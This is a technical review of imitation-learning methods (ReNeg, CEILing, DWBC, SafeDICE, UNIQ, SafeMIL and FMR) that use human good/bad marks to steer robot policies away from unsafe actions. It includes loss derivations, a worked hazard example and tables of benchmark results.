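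### ReNeg: learning from deliberate swerves

Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019) tried negative weights on a simulated car in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*. They wanted recordings of a car recovering from mistakes without letting an untrained network drive, so a person drove badly on purpose. They collected about an hour of data: 20 minutes of good driving, 20 of swerving from side to side, and 20 of drifting to one edge of the road, staying there and returning.

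The good driving all received a score of +1. For the rest, a critic gave feedback with a steering wheel, turning it in the direction in which the car should have steered more. The researchers had considered a slider but found it unintuitive, because the right score would jump suddenly when a car heading off the road began to turn back. They scaled each correction c to lie between −1 and 1 and converted it into feedback f:

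- If the critic turned the same way as the car was already steering, or by no more than about 5 degrees, then f = 1 − |c|.
- If the critic turned the other way, then f = −|c|.

So if the car was steering left, the action scored +0.7 when the critic turned a further 0.3 to the left and −0.3 when the critic turned 0.3 to the right.

With θ for the recorded steering angle and θ̂ for the network's prediction, the loss for each image is

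$$L = f\,(\theta - \hat{\theta})^2$$

When f is 1, this is the squared error that engineers commonly use to clone continuous actions. When f is negative, the network lowers its loss by moving away from the recorded angle, but the mark doesn't indicate which direction is better. Beck and colleagues give the example of a bad recorded angle of −1 when the best angle is +1. A network that currently predicts −2 will move further left, away from both. A learner that tried out its own actions would eventually find the better angle on the other side, but this network trains only on recorded actions, and each pass through the data pushes it further from the bad example in the same direction.

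The loss also breaks down when bad examples outweigh good ones. Suppose that in one state there is one good example at an angle of 0.2 and two bad ones at −0.2, with scores of +1 and −1. The total loss is then

$$(\hat{\theta} - 0.2)^2 - 2(\hat{\theta} + 0.2)^2$$

The loss falls without limit as the predicted angle grows, so the good example has no effect on the result. Even a majority of good examples may not prevent a bad result. With three good examples and two bad ones at the same angles, the loss has a minimum, but it is at 1.0, the sharpest turn available, rather than 0.2.

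Beck and colleagues tried two ways around this. The first was a loss of |θ − θ̂| raised to the power 2f, which is infinite when the network copies a bad angle exactly and falls as its angle moves away from the bad one. Training converged only after they scaled the negative scores down to a tenth. The second was another network, FNet, which learned to predict the critic's feedback for any image and angle, so that the car could pick the angle with the best predicted score. FNet's predictions depended little on the angle. Feedback was nearly always bad when the car was in a bad position, except for the brief moment when it turned back, so FNet learned to recognise bad positions but not good recoveries.

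The simple weighted loss worked best. The researchers trained three networks with it and three by cloning only the examples with positive feedback, which directly compared pushing away from the negative examples with dropping them. They let each network drive eight times and timed how long the car went before it crashed or all four tyres left the road. The networks trained with negative feedback lasted more than 1.5 times as long on average as the cloning networks, and their results varied less.

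It is also a small one. The cloning networks treated every positive example alike, while the others also used how positive each score was. However, in earlier tuning runs that differed only in the negative examples, keeping them also gave better results. Time before a crash is an indirect measure of safety, and one of the better versions during tuning lasted only about 30 seconds.

Dropping did better in Beck's follow-up a year later. On synthetic data, where the right action was a known curve, discarding every action with a large correction did "surprisingly well". The best method used the size of the correction to set how far the prediction should be from the recorded action. If the recorded angle is 0.5 and the critic's correction is 0.4, the loss is zero when the prediction is about 0.4 away from the recorded angle, and it grows when the prediction is much closer or much further. This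 still pushes the network away from bad actions, but only to a set distance. On the driving data, the comparison was inconclusive.

### CEILing: discard what the teacher cannot correct

Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, combine good and bad marks with corrections in a method called CEILing, which trains a robot arm while a person watches. The loss for each step is

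$$L(s,a) = -q\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The label q is 1 while the robot is doing well. If it goes wrong and the teacher can easily fix the movement, she steers it with a remote controller, and the corrected action gets q = α. If she can't fix it, she presses a button that sets q to 0 until the robot is back on track. A label of 0 only drops the action. α is the number of uncorrected steps divided by the number of corrected ones. If the teacher corrects a fifth of the steps, α is 4, so the corrections count as much in total as everything else.

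The robot first learns from 10 demonstrations and then practises for 100 episodes, or about 20 minutes. In the study, ten people trained the robot on four simulated tasks, with three people for each combination of task and method. The alternatives included HG-DAgger, which learns only from corrected steps, and IWR, which also learns from the robot's other actions but cannot discard mistakes that the teacher failed to correct. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes after training.

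| Method | Close microwave | Push button | Take lid off saucepan | Unplug charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 10 demonstrations | 78 | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| Good and bad marks only | 81 | 41 | 42 | 32 |
| HG-DAgger | 71 | 75 | 76 | 73 |
| IWR | 89 | 91 | 85 | 83 |
| CEILing | 92 | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Cloning, 100 demonstrations | 88 | 80 | 56 | 74 |

Good and bad marks alone helped little on the three harder tasks. Chisari and colleagues suggest that slightly mistimed presses let poor actions into the training data. Once corrections were available, dropping bad steps added 3 percentage points on two tasks and 11 and 12 on the others, based on a comparison of IWR and CEILing. On a physical arm, CEILing succeeded in 83% to 95% of episodes after about an hour or less of training, with people correcting at most 24% of the steps.

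These success rates don't show how often the arm did something dangerous while attempting the task. CEILing also shares DAgger's advantage over learning from a fixed set of recordings, because the teacher responds to the robot's own mistakes.

### Marks on whole demonstrations

The methods described so far need someone to judge individual steps. A reviewer with thousands of recordings is more likely to label a few whole demonstrations as good or bad and leave the rest unlabelled. The learner then has to work out which unlabelled behaviour resembles the labelled examples.

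Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, do this with a method called DWBC. It starts from a small expert set and a large unlabelled one. A second network, the discriminator, gives each recorded action a number d between 0 and 1 for how expert-like it seems. Simply training it to separate the two sets would not work, because it would learn to give 0 to everything in the unlabelled set, including the good behaviour hidden there. DWBC corrects for this with a number η, the share of the unlabelled set that is good:

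$$L_d = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{E}[-\log d] + \mathbb{E}_{U}[-\log(1-d)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{E}[-\log(1-d)]$$

E is the expert set and U is the unlabelled set. The last term cancels the penalty that the middle term puts on the hidden good behaviour. If the discriminator depended only on the state and action, its ideal output would be η times the action's frequency in the expert set, divided by its frequency in the unlabelled set.

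In the example, all 10 expert demonstrations and 2 of the 50 unlabelled ones go round the hazard. With η at its true value of 0.04, d is 0.04 × 1 / 0.04 = 1 for going round and 0 for the other actions. DWBC then clips d to between 0.1 and 0.9 and clones each unlabelled action with a weight of 1/(1 − d), so going round has a d of 0.9 and a weight of 10. If the engineers guessed η = 0.02, d for going round would be 0.5 and its weight only 2.

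The weight on an unsafe action never falls below 1/0.9 (about 1.11). With a perfect discriminator, the 2 safe passages in the unlabelled set count as 20, the 45 unsafe ones as 50 and the 3 that turn back as about 3.3. Trained on this set alone, the robot would still cut through 68% of the time, compared with 90% without the weights. The expert set has a separate weight and makes the policy more likely to go round, but the unsafe examples stay in the loss.

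This matters less for Xu and colleagues' purpose, which was to learn a task well from poor data. DWBC earned the highest reward on 27 of 36 simulated tasks. In one of them, a hopping robot had a single labelled expert demonstration, with nine more left unlabelled among 1,000 runs of random movement. DWBC scored 86.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, against 24.2 for cloning the one demonstration and 2.3 for cloning the unlabelled data. But the tests did not measure safety, and unsafe shortcuts may be harder to tell apart from expert movement than random movement is, because they can look skilled.

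Later work found further weaknesses in the discriminator. DWBC also gives it the policy's log-probabilities as input, and *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) points out that its output is then not guaranteed to estimate how common each action is. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) argues that weighting actions by their likeness to the expert set wastes good behaviour outside that set. For example, no expert turns back at the hazard, so turning back gets the same low weight as driving through. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) warns that the discriminator tends to become biased when the expert set is much smaller than the other data, as it usually is.

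The same technique works with a small set of bad demonstrations in place of the expert set. The discriminator's output, d, then estimates how bad each action looks, and the cloning weight is 1 − d, which can fall to zero. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adapts DWBC to use both kinds of label, with one discriminator for good behaviour and another for bad, and subtracts the bad-behaviour score from the good-behaviour score.

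### SafeDICE: subtract the bad behaviour

*SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) also starts from a few demonstrations known to be bad and many unlabelled ones. The paper first considers moving the policy as far as possible from the bad behaviour, measured by KL divergence. The divergence has no upper limit, so this fails for the same reason as a negative weight, and the paper subtracts the bad behaviour instead.

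Let d^N be how often each state and action occurs in the bad behaviour, d^P the same for the good behaviour, and d^U for the unlabelled data. If a share α of the unlabelled data is bad, then

$$d^U = (1-\alpha)\,d^P + \alpha\,d^N \quad\text{so}\quad d^P = \frac{d^U - \alpha\,d^N}{1-\alpha}$$

Since α is unknown, SafeDICE estimates it as the smallest value of d^U/d^N in the data. This assumes that bad demonstrators take some action that good ones almost never take. Nearly all the unlabelled examples of that action then come from bad demonstrators, so its ratio is approximately their share of the unlabelled data.

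If all 60 demonstrations in the example are treated as unlabelled, and the reviewer supplies a few separate recordings that all cut through the hazard, the ratio for cutting through is 0.75/1, so the estimate of α is 0.75. Subtracting gives 0.80 for going round, 0 for cutting through and 0.20 for turning back, the same as if she had marked and dropped all 45 unsafe passages.

A network then finds the long-run pattern of behaviour closest to d^P that a policy could produce. The policy learns this pattern by cloning the unlabelled data with only positive weights, even though the formula includes a subtraction.

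The estimate of α depends on the labelled bad recordings being typical of the unlabelled bad behaviour. Suppose the reviewer had chosen recordings that were bad for various reasons, and in a fifth of them the robot went round this hazard. Then d^N is 0.2 for going round and 0.8 for cutting through, and the estimate of α rises to 0.94. SafeDICE would attribute nearly all the careful passages to bad demonstrators, and the robot would go round 20% of the time and turn back 80%. That is safe here, but the robot would rarely cross the room. Underestimating α is more dangerous. Because α is the smallest ratio in the data, one underestimated ratio is enough to lower it. With α at 0.5, the robot would still cut through half the time.

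In Jang and colleagues' experiments on five simulated tasks, SafeDICE committed fewer safety violations than cloning, a bad-set version of DWBC and two other methods. The only exception was in the worst 10% of runs on one task, where some violations were unavoidable. Its lead grew as the number of labelled bad demonstrations fell from 50 to 5. But the unlabelled data came only from policies trained to be safe and policies trained without regard to safety, which suits the formula. Burnwal and colleagues object that real recordings vary in how safe they are, rather than being simply safe or unsafe.

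### UNIQ: move away from the bad behaviour

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, object that what remains after the subtraction may not be worth imitating. Their method aims directly for a large distance from the bad behaviour, using a different measure of distance from the one Jang and colleagues rejected. It has three steps:

1. Two networks estimate the ratio d^N/d^U for each unlabelled action. In the example, this is 1/0.75 = 1.33 for cutting through and 0 for the other actions.
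2. Another network learns long-run values Q(s, a) that imply low rewards where the ratio is high and high rewards overall.
3. The policy clones the unlabelled actions with weights of exp(Q − V), where V is a soft maximum of the values in that state.

The third step again uses only positive weights. Hoang and colleagues chose it because deriving a policy directly from the learned values can favour actions that are absent from the data and whose values are overestimated.

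The UNIQ experiments used simulated robots that move to goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The unlabelled data contained 1,600 bad demonstrations and 100, 400 or 1,600 safe ones. UNIQ had the lowest average cost in all 12 comparisons, but often earned much less reward. In the easiest version of one button-pressing task, its cost was 12.2 against 66.5 for SafeDICE, while its reward was 8.8 against 23.0. With a simulated car in place of the simpler robot, its cost was 35.9 against 116.2 and its reward 2.3 against 11.8. A robot that presses few buttons has fewer chances to hit anything, so some of the gain in safety may come from doing less. In the hardest version of a driving task, UNIQ kept nearly all its reward, but its cost was 53.1 against 55.5, a difference well within the reported spread.

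Hoang and colleagues say the rewards are low because few high-reward actions are left once the policy avoids the undesired ones. They also acknowledge that a bad demonstration may contain good actions, which UNIQ cannot identify. For example, most of a run that cuts through a hazard may be competent driving, and training a policy to avoid the whole run will tend to make it avoid that driving too.

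### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, also give costlier demonstrations less weight. They learn a cost for each step and clone every unlabelled demonstration with a weight of exp(−total cost/β), where β sets how sharply the weight falls as cost rises. With β = 1, a demonstration with a total cost of 5 gets about 1/55 the weight of one with a total cost of 1.

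To learn the cost, they compare groups of K bad demonstrations with groups of K unlabelled ones and train the cost to be higher for the bad group. A single unlabelled demonstration may be just as unsafe as a bad one, but a whole group of them is unlikely to all be unsafe. If a quarter of the unlabelled demonstrations are safe, as in the example, a group of 8 has a 90% chance (1 − 0.75⁸) of containing at least one safe demonstration, and a group of 16 has a 99% chance.

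In six simulated tasks, SafeMIL's median safety score was 3.7 times better than that of the best alternative, though a preference-based method was safer on one task. Burnwal and colleagues also compared weighting whole demonstrations with weighting individual steps, in both cases by 1 minus the estimated cost. Safety and reward were similar on the two tasks they tried. This suggests that marking individual steps may not always be worth the effort. However, the costs in both versions came from labels on whole demonstrations, so having a person mark the exact unsafe steps might work better.

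The same team's OSIL (2026) drops the assumption that unlabelled demonstrations are either safe or unsafe, and uses a learned cost as a constraint on the policy instead of as a weight. Poole and Lee's method (2026) uses marks on individual steps to reshape the policy's action probabilities during imitation.

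## How can feedback reshape the policy's action probabilities during imitation?

Poole and Lee's method, Feedback Manipulation Regularization (FMR), keeps every demonstration and adds a term to the otherwise unchanged imitation loss. This term grows when the policy gives high probability to actions that the reviewer marked as bad. Engineers can add it to cloning, DemoDICE, ReCOIL or any other imitation method that yields a probability for each action. FMR is an example of the direct route, and the robot needs no further practice.

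### From marks to a target policy

At each recorded step, FMR builds a corrected copy of the current policy and penalises the policy for differing from it. It starts from the mark h on that step, which is −1, 0 or +1, or larger in size after several quick presses. FMR converts the mark into a number τ, which Poole and Lee call a temperature, for every action available in that state:

- After a bad mark, the recorded action gets τ = β^|h| and all other actions get τ = 1.
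- After a good mark, the recorded action gets τ = 1 and all other actions get τ = β^h.
- Without a mark, every action gets τ = 1.

The setting β must be above 1, and Poole and Lee normally use 10. FMR then divides each action's probability by its temperature and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)/\tau(s,a)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{a'} \frac{\pi(a' \mid s)}{\tau(s,a')}$$

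"Temperature" is a loose name for τ here. Ordinary temperature scaling divides a network's scores by a temperature before converting them into probabilities, whereas FMR divides the probabilities themselves by τ, which is the same as subtracting log τ from each score.

The cloned policy from the hazard example goes round with probability 0.20, cuts through with 0.75 and turns back with 0.05. A bad mark on cutting through divides 0.75 by 10. The three numbers are then 0.20, 0.075 and 0.05, which add up to 0.325, so rescaling gives a target of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. Two quick presses would divide 0.75 by 100 and leave cutting through with 0.03 after rescaling. A good mark on going round instead divides the other two probabilities by 10, and the target becomes 0.71, 0.27 and 0.02.

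The penalty for differing from the target is a KL divergence. Because FMR builds the target from the policy itself, most of the formula cancels:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[\log \tau(s,a)] + \log Z(s)$$

Poole and Lee then drop log Z by comparing the policy with a target that they have not rescaled to add up to 1. What remains is the expected log temperature, averaged over the states in the demonstrations. With α for the strength of the correction, the full loss is

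$$L(\pi) = L_{\text{imitation}}(\pi) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}[\log \tau(s,a)]$$

The method can only redistribute probability among actions that the policy already gives some probability. Poole and Lee therefore assume that these include every action the human would approve of, since dividing and rescaling a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

### What the extra term amounts to

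Poole and Lee leave the term in this form, but writing out the sum over actions makes it much simpler. The algebra below is not in their paper, but it follows directly from their definitions.

After a bad mark, only the recorded action has a log temperature other than zero, so the step adds

$$\alpha\,|h|\,\log\beta\;\pi(\text{bad} \mid s)$$

to the loss. After a good mark, every action except the recorded one contributes, and the step adds α h log β (1 − π(good|s)). Apart from a constant, both are equal to −α log β · h(s, a) π(a|s). Minimising the term is therefore the same as maximising

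$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\big[h(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

This is the average mark the policy would get by choosing one action in each demonstrated state, with unmarked actions counting as 0. So FMR treats the marks as a reward for a single step and doesn't add them up over a run.

Poole and Lee present FMR as an alternative to methods built for contextual bandits, which are problems where a choice does not affect the next state, so it is a little surprising that the FMR term is itself a bandit objective. A bad mark at the hazard does not penalise the action that lined the robot up with it two steps earlier, unless the credit window includes that step or the reviewer marks it too.

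α and β act as a single setting because they appear only in the product α log β. Raising β from 10 to 100 has the same effect as doubling α.

### Why dropping the normaliser matters

Leaving out log Z looks like a shortcut, but the method would not work properly with it. For a single bad mark with β = 10, write p for the probability of the bad action. Then Z is 1 − 0.9p, and the exact divergence is

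$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = p\ln 10 + \ln(1 - 0.9\,p)$$

This is zero at p = 0, as it should be, but it is also zero at p = 1. If the policy is certain to cut through the hazard, dividing that probability by 10 and rescaling brings it back to 1, so the policy already matches its target.

The divergence peaks when the probability of the bad action, p, is about 0.68, and above that point gradient descent on the divergence would raise p. The cloned policy in the example is already above the peak, at p = 0.75. If training combined cloning with the exact divergence at α = 1, the loss would be lowest at p ≈ 0.91, so the reviewer's 45 bad marks would make the robot more likely to cut through.

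Without log Z, the penalty is p ln 10, which is linear in p and lowest at p = 0. The gradient is the same if we compute the target, hold it fixed while taking one step towards it, and then compute a new target. The false optimum appears only when the gradient also passes through the target, because changing the policy then moves the target too, which can reduce the divergence.

### The hazard example

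Suppose training combines cloning with FMR on all 60 demonstrations, with β = 10 and a mark of −1 on each of the 45 unsafe choices. The other two actions keep their ratio of four to one, because FMR doesn't distinguish between them. The loss, up to a constant, is

$$L(p) = -0.75\ln p - 0.25\ln(1-p) + 0.75\,\alpha\ln(10)\,p$$

At α = 1, it is lowest at p = 0.35. The robot goes round with probability 0.52 and turns back with probability 0.13. If it always takes the most probable action, it now goes round every time, but if it samples, it still cuts through about one time in three. At α = 10, the probability of cutting through falls to 0.04.

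It does not reach zero because the cloning loss still includes the 45 unsafe examples. For each of them, cloning raises the score of cutting through in proportion to 1 − p, while FMR lowers it in proportion to α ln β · p(1 − p). The two balance when

$$p = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln\beta}$$

With the default settings, this threshold is 0.43. Below that probability, a step marked as bad still teaches the policy to take the bad action, though less strongly than an unmarked step would. In the example, the safe demonstrations lower the probability from 0.43 to 0.35.

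An engineer could also drop the marked steps from the cloning loss but keep FMR's penalty on them, which Poole and Lee did not test. The table compares this combination with the simpler treatments, using the two kinds of reviewer error from the earlier examples. The first two columns of numbers give the probability of cutting through, so lower is better. The last column gives the probability of correctly driving straight just before the hazard when 45 late key presses land on that step, so higher is better.

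| Treatment of marked steps | Cuts through, all 45 marked | Cuts through, 40 of 45 marked | Drives straight, 45 misplaced marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Unlikelihood loss | 0 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| FMR, α = 1 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| FMR, α = 10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| FMR, α = 1, marked steps dropped from cloning | 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

FMR handles missed violations well because the penalty from the 40 marked steps also discourages the 5 she missed. But misplaced marks do more harm at a strong setting. At α = 10, they would make the robot almost stop doing something that was right in all 60 recordings.

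In every row, the probability taken from cutting through goes to the unmarked actions in proportion to how often they appear in the data. If the reviewer overlooked another unsafe shortcut in the data, it becomes more likely too.

### How hard each loss pushes

The three ways of pushing a policy away from a marked action differ mainly in when they push. Under softmax, the usual function for converting a network's scores into probabilities, raising an action's score slightly raises its probability by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives the following gradients on the score of a marked action:

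| Probability p of the marked action | FMR: p(1 − p) | Negative weight: 1 − p | Unlikelihood: p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The entries in FMR's column must also be multiplied by α ln β, which is 2.3 with the default settings. Their form matches a standard result, used in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), that the gradient is the action's probability times its advantage. If the bad action has a reward of −1 and every other action has a reward of 0, the policy's average reward is −p, so the bad action's advantage is −(1 − p). The unlikelihood column matches the derivation in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), which used that loss to stop language models from repeating themselves.

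As the unsafe action becomes rare, FMR and unlikelihood both push against it less, while a negative weight pushes harder. When the policy is nearly certain to take the unsafe action, unlikelihood pushes at full strength, but FMR hardly pushes at all.

This weakness comes from maximising an expected reward through softmax, so it is not specific to FMR. Razin, Zhou and colleagues prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) that the expected gradient for an input becomes very small when the reward hardly varies across the outputs the model is likely to give, even if those outputs are all poor. With one bad mark, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is close to zero when p is close to 1.

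Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, examine how many updates a policy needs to unlearn an action. In a problem with one state and two actions, they train a policy towards one action for n updates and then swap which action is right. With policy-gradient updates, which have the same form as FMR's term, the policy needs more than n further updates to return to its starting point. With cross-entropy updates, which have the same form as cloning the right action, it needs at most 2 + (1/η) log(1 + 2ηn), where η is the step size. For η = 1 and n = 1,000, that is at most 9 updates instead of more than 1,000.

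FMR always trains alongside an imitation loss, which can move the policy while FMR's own gradient is still small. In the hazard example, if the policy started at p = 0.99, cloning would lower the score for cutting through with a gradient of 0.24, and FMR would add only 0.02. Once cloning had brought p down towards 0.75, FMR would have the larger effect. This depends on the data containing safe examples of that state. If every recording of a certain corner is unsafe, cloning drives p towards 1, where FMR's marks have the least effect. The balance point of 0.43 still exists, but a policy that has already learned the unsafe action confidently may take a long time to reach it. Using FMR from the start of training, as Poole and Lee do, is therefore probably safer than adding it to a finished clone.

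### The test bed

Poole and Lee test FMR on five simulated tasks adapted from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark that assigns a cost to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a hazard area or exceeding a speed limit.

In two of the tasks, a robot starts somewhere in the upper right of a walled square and has to navigate to a fixed goal using a simulated lidar (a laser distance sensor). It can't detect the hazards, so it can only learn where they are from the demonstrations and the marks. In PathM, the high-overlap task, the safe route is a narrow diagonal corridor. In PathBB, the low-overlap task, the safe route follows the edges, and the robot must enter the goal from below.

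People recorded 50 expert demonstrations for each route, all of which reached the goal without a violation. They also recorded one set of 50 imperfect demonstrations, used for both tasks, which circle the goal without reaching it. A human evaluator then marked the imperfect set separately for each task, pressing "good" when the robot followed the safe route or moved towards it and "bad" when it strayed or seemed about to. A diagonal run could therefore get good marks for PathM and bad ones for PathBB. The evaluator judged whether the robot kept to a chosen route, not just whether it touched a hazard. The marks are therefore more informative than a record of violations, because some of them come before any harm.

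In the other three tasks, a simulated one-legged hopper (SlowHop), swimmer (SlowSwim) or two-legged walker (SlowWalk) must move forward without going too fast. Agents at various stages of training supplied the imperfect demonstrations, and a program assigned only bad marks. For the swimmer and the walker, it marked every step over the speed limit, and for the walker it also marked the 15 steps before a failure. For the hopper, it marked the moment speeding began and the next 50 steps. The expert sets are nearly clean, with violation rates of 0.01 for the hopper and 0.008 for the walker.

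Poole and Lee chose their own speed limits of 0.74 for the hopper, 0.75 for the swimmer and 1.50 for the walker. *V-OCBF* (2025) lists the benchmark's official limits as 0.74, 0.23 and 2.34. Poole and Lee's limit is thus more than three times the official one for the swimmer, and lower than the official one for the walker, so their results for these two are not directly comparable with those of studies that use the official limits.

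### Results with four imitation methods

Poole and Lee add FMR to cloning, DemoDICE, ReCOIL (from *Dual RL* (2023)) and IQ-Learn, which learns the value of each action from the demonstrations and derives its policy from those values. Their tables abbreviate IQ-Learn to IQL, which other papers use for a different algorithm. For methods that learn values, they convert the values into probabilities with softmax and apply the FMR term to those probabilities. They warn that large values give very lopsided probabilities, which probably limits the term's effect because its p(1 − p) gradient is small when p is near 0 or 1.

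They train each combination five times and average its last ten evaluations, each of 50 episodes. The table shows violation rates without and with FMR for 25 expert and 50 imperfect demonstrations.

| Task | Cloning | IQ-Learn | DemoDICE | ReCOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathM | 0.42 → 0.10 | 0.42 → 0.14 | 0.39 → 0.07 | 0.12 → 0.01 |
| PathBB | 0.39 → 0.20 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 0.38 → 0.22 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
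| SlowSwim | 0.18 → 0.03 | 0.17 → 0.03 | 0.09 → 0.01 | 0.004 → 0.000 |
| SlowHop | 0.51 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.06 | 0.14 → 0.05 |
| SlowWalk | 0.42 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.18 | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.24 → 0.06 |

The violation rate fell in all 20 cases. The methods without FMR did not use the marks, so the drop is good evidence that the marks contain useful information and that FMR can extract it. The comparison does not show whether FMR extracts more of it than other ways of using the same marks.

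The navigating robots also became better at the task. With cloning, success rose from 37% to 88% on PathM and from 34% to 65% on PathBB. The imperfect runs never reach the goal, so a clone that stops copying their detours is more likely to get there. On the speed-limited tasks, the effect on performance was mixed. The cloned hopper had been earning 1.26 times the expert's reward by speeding, and FMR brought it down to 1.05. The cloned walker fell from 0.99 to 0.79, so some of its extra safety came with worse performance on the task.

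Results were generally worse with only 10 expert demonstrations. ReCOIL with FMR still did well on PathM, where its violation rate fell from 0.15 to 0.02, but on SlowWalk the rate fell from 0.34 to only 0.17. Cloning's violation rate on PathBB fell from 0.44 to 0.33. DemoDICE hardly improved on SlowWalk, which Poole and Lee attribute to the large number of possible actions. The walker has six joints with three settings each, giving 729 combinations.

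Some of the paper's summary figures make the results look better than its tables do. The abstract's "up to 98%" reduction comes from SlowSwim, where violations were already rarest. For SlowHop, the text reports a 75% reduction across all methods and amounts of data, but with 25 expert demonstrations the reduction was 61% for cloning and 59% for IQ-Learn.

Cloning with FMR still left violation rates of 0.10 to 0.21 on every task except SlowSwim. The balance point of 0.43 may be part of the reason, since cloning still trains the policy on the marked actions at full weight. DemoDICE gives some actions less weight than others, and if it gives a marked action a weight of 0.1, the balance point drops to 0.043. The two methods differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

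Overlap between the two sets of demonstrations also made a clear difference. With 10 expert demonstrations, ReCOIL with FMR had a violation rate of 0.10 on PathBB, five times its rate on PathM. PathBB has so little overlap that the marks mostly identify what to avoid in places where the data doesn't show the right action. Poole and Lee conclude that FMR works well only if the imperfect demonstrations have some relevance to the safe behaviour.

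### Which parts of the method matter

Poole and Lee ran several further tests with ReCOIL, most of which changed one thing at a time. One of them incidentally measures how much the results vary by chance, which helps in interpreting the others. It used a second formula for good marks, in which the marked action gets a temperature below 1 and the other actions stay at 1. By the algebra above, this changes the loss only by a constant, so the two versions should train identically. On PathBB, their violation rates were 0.048 and 0.058 with 50 expert demonstrations, 0.073 and 0.053 with 25, and 0.097 and 0.109 with 10. Differences of about 0.02 on this task can therefore arise by chance.

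Removing the good marks from the navigation data made little difference. On PathM, violation rates fell slightly, from 0.014–0.020 to 0.007–0.009. On PathBB, they fell slightly with 50 and 25 expert demonstrations but rose from 0.097 to 0.134 with 10. Success rates changed by less than 4 percentage points throughout. This makes sense because cloning already does what a good mark on a demonstrated action is meant to do. A reviewer could probably save effort by pressing only "bad". SlowWalk may be an exception, since Poole and Lee got better results there by giving every expert step a good mark and doubling α.

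**Marks on only some demonstrations.** Poole and Lee next kept the marks on only a random 20% or 50% of the imperfect demonstrations. In both navigation tasks, 20% was only marginally better than no marks, while 50% was slightly worse than full coverage. The hazard example is similar. With α = 1, marking a fifth of the unsafe passages lowers the probability of cutting through only from 0.75 to 0.67, and marking half lowers it to 0.54. SlowHop followed the same trend, but coverage seemed to make no difference on SlowSwim or SlowWalk. Poole and Lee suggest that reviewers concentrate on the moments when a run leaves the safe route instead of marking runs at random, but they did not compare the two strategies directly.

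**Strength.** The paper tests α and β separately on PathBB with 10 expert demonstrations. Since only their product α ln β matters, the results belong in one table:

| α | β | α ln β | Success rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.134 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.71 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.191 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.71 | 0.098 |
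| 10 | 10 | 23 | 0.67 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 10 | 230 | 0.51 | 0.074 |

Apart from the 0.191, the violation rate falls or stays level as the strength increases. The rates on either side of that result are just under 0.10, so it is probably due to unlucky training runs, though the difference is larger than the repeated runs above would suggest. Strengths from about 2 to 20 seem to work. At 230, violations are rarest but the robot reaches the goal only half the time, so an engineer who looked only at the violation rate would choose a strength that makes the robot much less useful. ReCOIL without FMR had a success rate of 0.59 and a violation rate of 0.237 in the same setting.

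Spreading each key press over a credit window of the previous 300, 600 or 1,000 milliseconds gave violation rates of 0.124, 0.097 and 0.119, and success rates of 0.69, 0.71 and 0.76. The differences in violation rates are about the size chance could produce. The window's length may matter more when a reviewer marks brief violations than when they mark whole stretches of straying from a route, since those stretches usually last much longer than the window.

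All of these tests use a limited list of actions. Poole and Lee suggest that the second formula for good marks would make it easy to extend FMR to continuous actions, such as steering angles, but they have not tried it. One obstacle is that a continuous policy gives any exact angle a probability of zero, so a mark on a single recorded angle would contribute nothing to the expected log temperature. Engineers could use the probability density at that angle instead, but density has no upper limit, so good marks could push the policy to concentrate ever more narrowly on one angle. They could also spread each mark over nearby angles, but they would then have to decide how wide a range to cover.

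### Do bad marks make the policy more or less random?

Poole and Lee describe FMR as a form of entropy regularisation controlled by a human. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, and rewarding it is a common way to keep a policy from settling too early. The FMR term would be exactly such a reward if τ(s, a) were equal to π(a|s). In the main text, they write that bad marks raise entropy and good marks lower it, but in Appendix C.12, which maps the entropy of the trained navigation policies, they write the opposite.

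One of the two rules may be a slip, but neither can hold in general. In the hazard example, the cloned policy has an entropy of 0.69. With bad marks and α = 1, the probabilities become more even and the entropy rises to 0.97. With α = 10, the policy almost never cuts through and mostly goes round, so the entropy falls to 0.66. The marks are the same in both cases, and the robot is safer in both. A good mark can also raise or lower entropy, since it lowers the entropy of a policy that already favours the marked action but initially raises the entropy of one that favours a different action.

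## What happens when feedback is turned into a reward or a cost?

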